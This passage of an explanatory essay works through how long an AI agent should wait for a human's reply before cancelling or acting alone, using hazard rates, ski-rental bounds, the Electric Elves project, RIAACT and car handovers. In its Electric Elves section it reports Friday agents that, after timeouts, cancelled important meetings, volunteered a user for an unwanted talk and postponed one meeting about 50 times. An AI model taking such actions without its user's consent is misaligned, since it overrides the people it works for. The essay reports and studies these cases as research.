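| 0 | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 3 | 106 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 232 minutes | 0 |
| 20 | 412 minutes | 0 |

The deadline grows towards infinity for the faster engineer and falls to zero for the slower one, consistent with the all-or-nothing theorem for a known rate. If the replies are truly long-tailed, more data will not remove the deadline. An agent that always assumes memoryless replies could become too patient, because it would grow confident in an average rate that no longer applies after an hour of silence.

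### Delay costs that rise

The first few minutes of delay often do no harm, and the cost builds up later as other people begin to need the result. Suppose that the delay cost per minute is c(t) = bt, where b is now a growth rate, and that replies are memoryless with an average of 30 minutes. Each minute of holding has an expected gain of 48/30 = 1.6 throughout. The agent should stop when the delay cost reaches this level, at

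T = 1.6/b

With b = 0.04, the deadline is 40 minutes and the expected cost is 38.5, compared with 48 for waiting indefinitely. If delay costs rise twice as fast, the deadline halves to 20 minutes and the expected cost rises to 47. Waiting indefinitely would then cost 84, more than cancelling at once.

Because the delay cost starts at zero, it is worth holding for at least a short time even if the engineer is slow. The 60-minute engineer was not worth waiting for at a constant cost of 1 per minute, but with b = 0.04 the agent should wait up to 20 minutes for her, which lowers the expected cost from 60 to 52.8.

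Shimkin and Mandelbaum developed the general version of this rule for telephone callers. A caller's reward for getting through, R(t), may depend on how long she has waited, and so may the cost of another moment on hold, C′(t). The best time to hang up, if it is neither zero nor infinity, satisfies

h(T) = C′(T)/R(T)

which is hG = c again. An answer that loses value over time therefore creates a deadline in the same way as a rising delay cost. In the database example with the 30-minute engineer and a constant delay cost of 1, holding pays as long as the answer is worth more than 30. If its value falls from 48 by 0.5 a minute, perhaps because the clean-up is less useful close to a release, the agent should stop after 36 minutes.

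A sudden rise in the delay cost can also make it best to wait and then stop. If the delay cost is 1 per minute until five o'clock and 2 per minute afterwards, the agent should hold for the 30-minute engineer until five and then cancel, because the threshold of 1.6 lies between the two rates.

When the hazard rate and the delay cost both rise, they can cross several times, which is why Shimkin and Mandelbaum need extra conditions to rule out more than one good time to hang up. For the engineer who checks every 80 minutes, with b = 0.04, holding is worthwhile for the first 20 minutes, while the delay cost is low, and again after minute 60, when her next check is close, but not in between. A 20-minute deadline and holding until she answers both have an expected cost of 54.7. The deadline is better if delay costs rise slightly faster, and holding is better if they rise slightly more slowly. A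 myopic caller would leave at minute 20 in either case.

### Deadlines without a forecast

These deadlines all depend on a forecast of the reply time. An agent without a forecast can still limit how badly it does in the worst case, with an argument from the *ski rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she skis for fewer than b days, renting throughout is cheapest. Otherwise she should buy on the first day. If she rents until she has spent about b and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid had she known the number of days.

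Waiting for an answer is like renting, at a cost of 1 per minute, and stopping without one is like buying, at a cost of 48, the value of the lost answer. These costs exclude A = 12, the expected cost that remains even after an answer. If the agent knew the reply time in advance, it would wait for any reply that takes less than 48 minutes and otherwise stop at once, so its cost would be the smaller of 48 and the reply time in minutes.

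An agent with a deadline of G/c = 48 minutes does as well as it could have with hindsight if the reply comes before the deadline. Otherwise, it loses 48 to the delay and another 48 by stopping, a total of 96, compared with a hindsight loss of 48. It therefore never loses more than twice the hindsight loss. No other fixed deadline has this property. With a 24-minute deadline, the agent loses 72 if the reply would have come just afterwards, three times the hindsight loss of 24. With a 96-minute deadline, it loses 144 if no reply ever comes, three times the hindsight loss of 48. Adding the cost of 12 to both losses makes the worst case for the 48-minute deadline 108 against 60, a factor of 1.8.

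Karlin, Manasse and colleagues studied this problem in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, using a computer process that needs a lock held by another process. A lock gives a process exclusive use of some shared data. The waiting process can *spin*, which keeps the processor busy, or *block*, which frees the processor but later takes a fixed amount of time to restart. If it spins for as long as a restart would take and then blocks, it loses at most twice as much time as it would have if it had known in advance how long the wait would be. They state that no deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller factor.

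Choosing the deadline at random lowers the factor to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. In the database example, the random deadline lies between 0 and 48 minutes, and the chance of stopping at time t is proportional to e^(t/48), so later deadlines are more likely. The average deadline is 28 minutes. With this distribution, each extra minute the reply takes, up to 48 minutes, adds 1.58 to the agent's expected loss, partly because the agent may wait longer and partly because it is more likely to have given up too soon.

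An agent that knows the distribution of reply times still gains nothing by randomising its deadline. Randomising lowers the factor for the worst-case reply time, because the reply time that is worst for one fixed deadline is not the worst for a deadline that varies.

Karlin and colleagues also derive a limit for an agent that knows the distribution of reply times. The random rule's average cost is within a factor of 1.58 of the cost with hindsight for every possible reply time, so the same bound holds on average for any distribution. The best fixed deadline for a known distribution must do at least as well, so not knowing when the reply will come raises such an agent's average cost, excluding A, by at most 58 percent. The increase reaches this limit when the engineer's reply time is memoryless and averages exactly 48 minutes. Every deadline then has an average cost of 48, compared with 30.3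 with hindsight.

### What the guarantee gives up

The factor of 2 is a worst-case guarantee. The table compares expected costs, including A, to show how much an agent loses on average by using the 48-minute deadline when a better plan exists.

| Replies | Best plan | Cost of best plan | Cost of 48-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, average 10 minutes | hold | 22 | 22.3 |
| Memoryless, average 30 minutes | hold | 42 | 45.6 |
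| Memoryless, average 60 minutes | stop at once | 60 | 66.6 |
| Checks every 80 minutes | hold | 52 | 64.8 |
| Checks every 120 minutes | stop at once | 60 | 79.2 |
| Long-tailed, average 40 minutes | stop after 52 minutes | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| 10% never answered, others average 10 minutes | stop after 35 minutes | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| Never answered | stop at once | 60 | 108 |

The 48-minute deadline is nearly as good as the best plan for the two engineers for whom a limited wait is best. It does worse when the hazard rate rises, because the agent gives up as an answer is becoming likely. For the engineer who checks every 80 minutes, it raises the expected loss by a quarter. The loss is largest when nobody answers. If most requests went unanswered, an agent that kept the same deadline would keep losing 48 on each one.

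Learning from earlier waits avoids much of this. In the lock problem, Karlin and colleagues propose that the process record past waits and use the deadline that would have been best for those waits. They also give a cruder version that uses only the last wait. In the database example, the agent would wait up to 48 minutes if the last reply took less than 48 minutes and otherwise cancel at once. Its total cost is at most about three times the hindsight cost, even if an opponent chooses the reply times. In *Empirical Studies of Competitive Spinning on a Shared-Memory*, Karlin, Li and colleagues tested such rules on lock-waiting times from five parallel programs. Rules that spin for a while and then block did better than the standard practice of blocking immediately, and the rules that adapted to earlier waits did best.

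### Using a forecast that may be wrong

Newer research on ski rental asks how far one can rely on a forecast while keeping some protection against a wrong one. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, starts with the obvious rule. Applied to the waiting agent, the rule is to hold until the answer comes if the forecast reply time is below 48 minutes, and otherwise to stop at once. This is ideal if the forecast is right, but if the agent expects a reply in ten minutes and none ever comes, its loss has no limit.

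They replace it with a rule that has a trust setting, λ, between 0 and 1. The agent stops after 48λ minutes if the forecast is 48 minutes or more, and after 48/λ minutes if it is shorter. With λ = 0.5, the two deadlines are 24 and 96 minutes. The agent then loses at most 1.5 times the least it could have lost with hindsight if the forecast is right, and at most three times if it is wrong. In general, these limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ, so a smaller λ, which means more trust in the forecast, lowers the first limit and raises the second. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the forecast and always stops after 48 minutes.

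A single predicted reply time can't justify a limited wait, because an agent that knew when the reply would come should either hold until then or stop at once. Kim and Fan (2026) therefore use a forecast of the whole distribution in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*. In one of their cases, scaled to the database example, 80 percent of replies arrive after 16 minutes and the rest after 80. An agent that looked only at the average, 28.8 minutes, would hold until the answer came, at an expected cost of 40.8. If no reply had come and it stopped just after 16 minutes instead, the expected cost of that plan would be 37.6.

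To guard against bad forecasts, Kim and Fan's *clamp policy* finds the best deadline for the forecast distribution and, if it lies outside the range from 48λ to 48/λ minutes, moves it to the nearest end of that range. The result can be a poor choice within the range, as another of their examples shows. Scaled to the database example, replies take 32 or 96 minutes with equal chance and λ is 1/3, so the permitted deadlines run from 16 to 144 minutes. Kim and Fan call stopping just after 32 minutes optimal. It has the lowest cost within the range, 68, but cancelling at once costs only 60. The clamp policy would move the true optimum, zero, to 16 minutes, at a cost of 76. An agent that needs the protection should instead choose the lowest-cost deadline within the permitted range.

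Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, also change the standard of comparison from hindsight to the best deadline for the true distribution of reply times. Even an agent with a perfect forecast of that distribution looks bad against hindsight, because it can't know which reply time will occur. Under their standard, any loss comes from errors in the forecast or from the precautions against them.

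Their rule has two precautions. First, the agent adds a margin of √G minutes, about seven in the example, to the best deadline for the forecast. Without the margin, if many replies are forecast to arrive at 30 minutes and the agent stops then, an error of one minute could waste the whole wait. Second, the rule limits very long waits. Once the forecast chance of continued silence falls to 1/√G, about 14 percent, the agent waits only √G more minutes and then stops. The extra loss is at most of the order of √G if the forecast is right, and of the order of G log G however wrong it is. Cui and Dinitz prove that, up to constant factors, no rule with as small an extra loss under a correct forecast has a smaller worst-case loss.

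For the long-tailed engineer, the agent would stop after 59 minutes instead of 52, which adds less than 0.1 to the expected cost. For the memoryless 30-minute engineer, holding as long as it takes is best if the forecast is correct. The rule instead sets a deadline of about 65 minutes, which raises the expected cost from 42 to 44. If this engineer has left the company and the forecast is useless, the agent cancels at the deadline and loses 125.

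## When should the deadline change with the situation?

An agent can choose its deadline when it sends the request, and keep to it, if the hazard rate, the delay cost and the stopping cost depend only on how long it has waited. The condition fails if the agent observes something during the wait that changes one of these quantities. Two requests can then be equally old and call for opposite decisions. Let x stand for what the agent currently observes, such as whether the engineer is online. The Bellman equation becomes

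V(t, x) = the smaller of K(t, x) and d + qA + (1 − q) × average V(next step, next x)

where d, q and A can also depend on t and x. The solution is a boundary in time and state, which gives the times at which the agent should stop for each value of x.

An agent has to move its deadline only if news arrives during the wait that could change its decision. An agent that checks the engineer's calendar once, when it asks for help, can pick a deadline for that request and keep it, even if other requests get different deadlines.

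### An engineer who is away from her desk

Suppose the engineer replies in 5 minutes on average when she is at her desk and in 60 when she is away. These are the averages Scerri and colleagues estimated for office workers at a workstation and on a handheld device. She is away now, will return after 20 minutes on average, and will then stay at her desk. All these times are memoryless, and the other numbers come from the database example.

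While she is away, each minute of waiting gains 48/60 = 0.8 and loses 1, so under the look-ahead rule the agent should cancel, at a cost of 60. But if it holds, one of two things happens after 15 minutes on average. With a chance of one in four, she replies while still away, which leaves the usual cost of 12. Otherwise she returns first, and the agent then expects a cost of 17, which is 5 for the delay and 12 after the answer. The total is

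15 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 17 = 30.75

or about half the cost of cancelling.

The monotone case doesn't apply here because the agent can leave the set of states in which waiting another minute isn't worthwhile. Once the engineer returns, a minute of waiting gains 48/5 = 9.6. The look-ahead calculation leaves out the chance that she returns. Her return would lower the expected loss from 60 to 17, a gain of 43, and there is a 1 in 20 chance of it each minute, so it adds 2.15 to the look-ahead gain of 0.8. A minute of waiting therefore gains 2.95 and loses 1.

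The agent should keep waiting until her return becomes very unlikely. It loses a net 0.2 for each minute she is away, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of her return is at least 0.2/43 per minute, or an average return time of about 215 minutes. If she typically stays away longer than that, the agent should cancel.

In this example, an agent that gives up after 5 minutes has an expected cost of 57.3, because the person it is waiting for has usually not come back by then. A 30-minute timeout lowers the expected cost to 36.9. The agent doesn't need to check whether she is at her desk, because it should hold either way.

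### An engineer who may log off

Watching matters when the agent should act differently in different states. Suppose the engineer is online and would reply in 30 minutes on average if she stayed online. She could log off at any moment, after an hour on average, and she won't answer once she has logged off.

If the agent can see her status, it should hold while she is online and cancel as soon as she logs off. She replies or logs off after 20 minutes on average, and the reply comes first two times in three. The expected cost is 20 + (2/3) × 12 + (1/3) × 60 = 48.

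If the agent can't see her status, it has to infer it from her silence. The best deadline is then about 21 minutes, with an expected cost of 54.9. With that deadline, the agent sometimes cancels while she is still online and about to answer, and sometimes keeps waiting after she has gone home. Seeing her status raises the saving over cancelling at once from about 5 to about 12. No deadline fixed when the agent asks could achieve this, because the right time to stop is the moment she leaves, which nobody knows yet.

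### Evidence, fallbacks and harm already done

The agent's own belief can also change the best deadline. In the example of the 30-minute engineer, if the delay cost starts at zero and grows by 0.04 each minute, the best deadline depends on p, the chance that deleting the table is wrong.

| p | Value of an answer, G | Stop after | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.8 | 16 minutes | proceed |
| 6% | 56.4 | 47 minutes | either |
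| 20% | 48 | 40 minutes | cancel |
| 50% | 30 | 25 minutes | cancel |
| 80% | 12 | 10 minutes | cancel |

Suppose the agent starts at p = 20 percent and, 10 minutes into the wait, finds a comment in the code that mentions the table. If p rises to 50 percent, the deadline moves from 40 minutes to 25. If the agent finds the comment 30 minutes into the wait, it should cancel immediately. Evidence that the table is unused can also change what the agent does at the deadline. These deadlines assume that no further evidence will arrive.

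A fallback may also become more costly while the agent waits. Suppose cancelling costs 60 now, but will cost 200 once a colleague merges an update that makes the preparations for the clean-up hard to undo. Before the update, the 30-minute engineer is worth waiting for. After it, holding has an expected cost of 70, which is 30 for the delay plus a one-in-five chance of a cancellation that costs 200. Because 70 is more than the 60 it costs to cancel before the update, an agent that knows when the update is due should cancel just before it if the engineer has not replied. If the update could come at any moment, the agent should cancel at once when the average time to the update is below about 17 minutes, and otherwise hold. If the update has already happened, the agent should hold, because cancelling would now cost 200.

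Some fallbacks take time to carry out. If undoing the preparations takes 15 minutes, the agent has to start at least 15 minutes before the update. If each new batch of data adds a minute to that work, each batch makes the deadline a minute earlier.

Finally, waiting can become right again after the harm from delay has happened. Suppose the clean-up is meant for a release, and missing the release adds a loss of 50. Delay otherwise adds only 0.1 per minute, and the engineer takes 60 minutes on average. The agent should hold until just before the release and then cancel, because holding through it would mean a loss of 50 + 6 + 12 = 68, compared with 60 for cancelling. But suppose the agent's server is down when it should cancel, and the release goes out without the clean-up. When the agent restarts, the 50 is lost whatever it does. Holding from then on adds a loss of 18 and cancelling still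 adds 60, so it should hold. If the release can go out early or late, the agent needs to know whether it has gone out, and the time since the request is a poor substitute for knowing this.

### Three designs for an office assistant

The Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute went through all three ways of handling an unanswered request: waiting indefinitely, a fixed timeout, and a policy that depends on the situation. The researchers had set out to study how software agents coordinate. *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on the project (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), says they ran into several issues they had not anticipated, including how much an agent should decide for itself.

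Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might be driving or in another meeting when Friday asked.

In the first design, Friday learned from its user's past choices by building two decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules fitted to examples. One tree determined what to do and the other whether to ask the user first. When Friday asked, it waited for an answer with no time limit, and the other participants waited too.

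The researchers then added a timeout. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that performance improved at first, but that the system made serious mistakes once it ran around the clock. They list four:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout forced it to choose.
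- A Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, after another timeout.

Only the second and fourth mistakes involved the timeout, and in both cases the length of the wait was only part of the problem. When the five minutes were up, Friday proceeded with whatever action its learned rules selected, even if it was risky, when it should have fallen back. A five-minute timeout followed by a safe default, such as leaving the meeting as it was and telling the others that the user hadn't replied, would probably have prevented both mistakes. The 50 postponements happened because each one seemed minor on its own and Friday never added up the nuisance to everyone else.

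### Planning over locations

The third design replaced the trees with a Markov decision process that had about 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state recorded the time relative to the meeting, the user's location, any reply, and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. In each state Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. The model included the chance that the user would move in the next interval, for example from the office to the meeting room.

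A policy earned a higher reward if the meeting took place, and a higher one still if Friday's user was there. The reward fell if people had to wait, or if Friday rescheduled the meeting or interrupted the user. The penalty for interrupting was larger for a message to a phone than for a dialog box on a workstation. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which ruled out a repeat of the 50 postponements.

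Under one of the resulting policies, how long Friday waits depends on where the user goes, unlike with a timer. Friday first asks the user. If the user then moves to one particular location without answering, Friday keeps waiting, but if the user moves on to another, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

Users could also set their own rules. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them whenever they were in their office at meeting time. The planner then searched for the best policy that obeyed these rules. When the researchers combined ten rules from all the users, the rules eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 percent, but still left many decisions to the planner.

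Between June and December 2000, ten people used the system heavily and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues write that the agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

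They also calculated the expected utility of simple plans for a user who stays in one place. Higher is better.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
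| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The user is active in the small meeting and passive in the large one. Asking and then acting is best or close to best in every row, but its advantage over acting without asking ranges from 0 to 27. Asking doesn't help when the user is away from the department and the meeting is large, because she answers slowly while many people wait.

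The enormous negative numbers come from the exponentially growing delay costs and are unrealistic, since a colleague's lateness wouldn't cause a loss of 10¹⁷ times the value of a meeting. With a more moderate cost curve, waiting indefinitely might still lose, but by far less.

Friday's policies agree well with the table. Friday often postponed the meeting before asking, which the simple plans leave out. It then took the steps with the highest utility in each row, apart from a tie in the fifth. This agreement suggests that the simple equations capture most of what the larger model does. It is weaker evidence that either describes people accurately, because both rely on rough estimates of reply times and costs.

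The deployment is encouraging, but it can't show how much the moving deadline contributed, because the researchers changed the timeout, the way Friday chose its actions and the penalties for bad ones at the same time, with no comparison group. The users belonged to the research group testing the system, and some adapted to it, for example by arriving a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether the decisions were optimal, because user feedback is subjective. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) report in *Beyond the elves* that the project's deployment of a related system for travellers at the US defence research agency DARPA did not go exactly as planned.

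### Paying to postpone the deadline

Friday could also buy time by moving a meeting back, which annoyed the participants but spared them the wait in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues give the condition for such a step in their second lemma. Postponing is worthwhile if and only if

expected delay cost without it − expected delay cost with it > cost of postponing

where both expectations are averages over the possible reply times.

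In the database example too, postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Suppose the delay penalty again grows by 0.04 each minute, and the agent has waited 20 minutes without an answer. It can postpone the release by 20 minutes, which resets the delay penalty to zero. The table shows the largest loss it should accept in exchange for postponing.

| Engineer's average reply time | Expected cost without postponing | Expected cost after postponing | Most it should pay |
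|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 53.5 | 38.5 | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 52.8 | 7.2 |
| 120 minutes | 60 | 58.1 | 1.9 |

Postponing is more valuable here than if the agent had to either cancel now or hold until she answered, because the agent can use the extra time and still cancel later.

Whether a second postponement helps depends on the costs. If each one annoys people more than the last, the agent should soon stop. Even if each one annoys people equally, when delay costs accelerate, the first postponement slows their growth, so the second saves less. The third lemma in the same paper proves that there is no general limit, since any number of postponements is optimal for some combination of costs and reply times. This is a reason to plan the whole sequence in advance. A single 20-minute postponement may annoy people less than four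 of five minutes, but an agent that considers only the next five minutes may never compare the two.

Scerri and colleagues tested whether such plans matter outside their office by generating random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70 percent of them, the best plan transferred control more than once. When the penalty for delay grew slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, the best plan was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to reply before the agent decided for itself. Longer plans were most common between these extremes. The 70 percent applies only to problems like these, which all assumed memoryless reply times, an exponentially growing penalty for delay and an agent that could decide instantly.

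### Deadlines measured in seconds

Most of Friday's 2,800 states came from dividing time into small steps. When a few seconds matter, long steps may miss the right moment to act, but very short ones require a lot of computation. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) instead treat time as continuous. For each situation, their planner computes each action's expected utility as a function of the time left, and the agent switches actions where the curves cross.

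The test case is a simulated city fire in which six fire-engine agents and a human commander must divide the engines among several fires before the flames spread. The model tracks who has control of the decision and whether the human and the agents disagree. When decisions come in time, a human's saves an average of 6.75 buildings out of ten and an agent's saves 5.5. But the human needs about three seconds to decide, while an agent needs only half a second.

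If the human has control and more than 3.6 seconds remain before the fire spreads, the best policy is to let her decide. With less time than that, the agents should take over. If the agents have control, they should hand the decision to her if more than 3.9 seconds remain. Both deadlines depend on when the fire will spread, so if the wind changed and the fire spread sooner, the agents would have to take over sooner too.

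The agents can also spend time resolving a disagreement. When this takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five, they should try to resolve a disagreement over their own decision only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. With less time, they should carry out the decision as it stands.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the policies in a disaster simulator, where the agents disagreed with a simulated human's decision and the fires would spread in 8.7 seconds. Over 50 runs per setting, agents that followed the computed policy saved more buildings on average than agents that always accepted or always rejected the human's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. This makes sense, since a process that takes three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one, almost always finishes within 8.7 seconds, while one that averages 12 seconds, with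 a standard deviation of two, does so only about 5 percent of the time. Even in the 12-second case, the difference was statistically significant.

The simulated human followed the same distributions that the planner used, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the planner's distributions are wrong. A real commander might also take longer to decide if control keeps moving between her and the agents.

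A 2009 extension of RIAACT added actions that the agent can interrupt at any moment. An agent that can't interrupt a request must either not ask or wait for the answer however long it takes. For the engineer whose reply times are long-tailed and average 40 minutes, this restriction raises the expected cost from 37.9 to 52.

### Someone must always be able to act

So far, we have assigned each danger a numerical loss, and the agent has chosen the plan with the lowest expected loss. For a self-driving car, a designer may prefer a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) consider a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, while the human can drive on all of them. They call a state *live* if whoever is in control can act in it. On a mapped road, the state is live whether or not the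 driver is paying attention, but on an unmapped road it is live only if the human is in control.

They call a policy *strong* if it guarantees that the system stays in live states, and *weak* otherwise. A strong policy can't assume that the driver will respond, because an attempt to hand over control can fail. The car has to start asking early enough, and it needs another way to stay in live states if she doesn't take over.

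Wray and colleagues plan the handover separately from the route. They model the handover as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the full state from imperfect signals. The state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and her condition, such as whether she is distracted. The car's sensors give noisy information about her condition. At each step the car can send another message, usually a more insistent one, or abort by pulling over. The route planner then uses the chance of a successful handover to choose roads, so a car with a sleepy driver might take a longer route that it can drive by itself.

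The guarantee limits how long the car can wait, and that limit changes with the car's situation. If the mapped road ends in 90 seconds and pulling over takes 20, the car can wait for its driver for at most 70 seconds. If roadworks block the hard shoulder for the last 40 of the 90 seconds, the limit drops to 30. If traffic slows down, the car can wait longer. A fixed 60-second timer would be too long with the roadworks and needlessly short without them.

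An answer can also come too late to be useful. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, cites research in which drivers who didn't look across a bend about 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. A driver who grabs the wheel two seconds before the mapped road ends has answered, but her answer may be almost useless. The car should therefore base its deadline on how long she needs to understand the road, as well as how long it needs to pull over.

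Zilberstein asks whether a system can survive if a person neglects to respond in time. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities. It then keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for engineers to work out a new plan. A rover with a flat battery that it can't recharge has reached a *dead end*, a state from which it can no longer achieve its goal even with human help. Zilberstein proposes that planners prioritize avoiding dead ends over reducing the cost of reaching the goal, and allow idle actions that give people more time to respond.

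This ordering helps when L is hard to estimate, because the designer only has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, not whether one of them is 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad as a minute's delay. It still relies on assumptions about the world. The car is safe only if it can pull over, and Wray and colleagues assume that it always can. Zilberstein's definition of a strong system also assumes that the person will eventually act. If nobody ever comes, a rover in safe mode stays safe for as long as its hardware lasts but never finishes its task. The agent then still needs a deadline for giving up on the task, and the cost comparison applies again among the safe options.

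### Why a fixed timeout may still be better

If the agent's model is correct, a state-dependent deadline can't do worse than a fixed timeout, because the agent could always ignore what it observes, but a state-dependent deadline can do worse if the model is wrong.

Suppose the engineer is equally likely to be at her desk or away when the agent asks for help. She takes 5 minutes on average to reply if she is at her desk and 300 if she is away, so the agent should cancel if she is away. Waiting has an expected cost of 17 when she is at her desk, and cancelling costs 60, so an agent that can see her desk has an expected cost of 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 60 = 38.5. An agent that can't see it should give up after about 30 minutes, at an expected cost of 39.4. The fixed timeout does almost as well because she would probably have replied within 30 minutes if she were at her desk.

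Now suppose the agent relies completely on a status indicator, which sometimes shows her as away when she is at her desk. Each time, the agent cancels at a cost of 60 when holding would have cost 17. The fixed timeout is better if the indicator wrongly shows her as away more than about 4 percent of the time she is there. An agent that knew this error rate could combine the indicator with the evidence from her silence, but the designer would first have to measure the rate.

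By contrast, knowing the status of the engineer who may log off was worth about 7, because she could log off at any moment during the wait and the agent could infer this only slowly from her silence. A faulty indicator would have to be wrong much more often to cancel out that advantage.

A fixed timeout is also predictable. If the engineer knows that requests lapse after 30 minutes, she can answer before her lunch break or tell a colleague to watch for them. If the deadline changes with evidence only the agent has seen, she may write a careful answer and find that the agent cancelled the request five minutes earlier. A fixed timeout is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check it by comparing two timestamps. For a policy with 2,800 states, the auditor would need a record of everything the agent observed and would have to judge whether its estimates were reasonable at the time.

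Small errors in those estimates often do little harm. When Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in Friday's reward function, the policy changed little near the values they had chosen but sharply elsewhere, so small errors could matter more to a designer who needs different weights. They also found that Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. If the penalty was low, mistakes mattered little, and if it was very high, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. G also rises and then falls, peaking where proceeding and falling back are equally bad.

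The best example of an unnecessary planner comes from the same project, which used auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings. Users' agents submitted bids over several days, and an auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting for more bids, or for the team leader's choice, and pick a speaker. The researchers first used a Markov decision process for this too. They then noticed that the circumstances barely varied, since the meetings were alike and the differences between individual bidders tended to cancel out. They replaced the planner with three lines of code that left the choice with the team leader for a while and then let the agent decide.

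Using the logs of three auctions, Scerri and colleagues compared when each version would have closed the bidding.

| Bids received | Time left when the planner closed the auction | Time left with three lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |

The closing times differ by a few hours at most, and both versions produced the same result. Three auctions are a small sample, and the short version wasn't quite a fixed timeout, because its estimate of the agent's decision quality rose with the number of bids. But the short version needed only one observation, while the planner used many.

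Designers can similarly give a waiting agent a short list of timeouts, such as one for when the engineer is online and another for when she is away, with an immediate fallback if she logs off. Each rule is easy to explain and to check against past requests. This list would provide most of the benefit in the examples with the engineer's desk and status, but it would not be enough for the car, whose limit changes continuously with its distance from the end of the mapped road.

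## What changes when many agents wait for the same people?

So far, the engineer's reply time has depended only on her own habits. If many agents send her questions, it also depends on how many are waiting. Each agent that holds makes those behind it wait longer, so a policy that is best for one agent can work poorly when they all adopt it.

Suppose one person takes ten minutes on average to look into and answer a request, so she can answer at most six an hour. Requests arrive at random, she takes them in order, and the time she spends on each is memoryless. If λ requests arrive per minute and she can answer µ per minute, the time from request to reply is also memoryless, with an average of 1/(µ − λ) minutes.

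| Requests per hour | Average reply time | Cost of holding | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 24 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 32 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 42 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 72 | 60 |
| 5.5 | 120 minutes | 132 | 60 |

The engineer who takes 30 minutes to reply and the one who takes 60 could therefore be the same person on two different days, with one more request arriving per hour on the slower day. That increase is enough to make holding the wrong choice for every agent.

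### Who stays in the queue

Mandelbaum and Shimkin work out what happens when every caller in a phone queue chooses the plan that is best for her, given what the others do. They prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium. Callers whose ratio of delay cost to benefit, c/G, is above a threshold θ leave at once if no operator is free. The others stay until someone answers. The threshold solves

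θ = mµ − λ × P(c/G < θ)

where m is the number of operators, µ is the number of callers each can serve per minute, λ is the number of callers per minute, and P(c/G < θ) is the share of callers with a ratio below θ. The right side is the hazard rate when exactly those callers stay. A higher threshold means more stayers, more congestion and a lower hazard rate, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of θ.

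With a single engineer, the same equation holds if delay counts until the answer arrives and the agents above the threshold cancel without asking. Suppose an agent needs her help every five minutes on average, twice as often as she can answer. The agents differ only in their delay costs, which are spread evenly between 0 and 4.8 per minute. An agent that had her to itself would wait ten minutes on average for an answer worth 48. Even at 4.8 per minute, that delay would cost no more than the answer is worth. If every agent ignored the others, they would all hold and the queue would grow without limit.

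c/G is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the share of agents below the equilibrium threshold θ is θ/0.1. The equation becomes θ = 0.1 − 0.2 × θ/0.1, which gives θ = 1/30. Agents hold if their delay cost is below 48/30 = 1.6 per minute, and the other two thirds cancel. Together, the agents that hold send four requests an hour and wait 30 minutes on average, which costs an agent at the threshold 48.

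The agents that are harmed most by delay are the ones that give up, so the engineer spends her day on the requests that could most easily have waited. This is a reason to handle urgent requests first, which the model doesn't allow.

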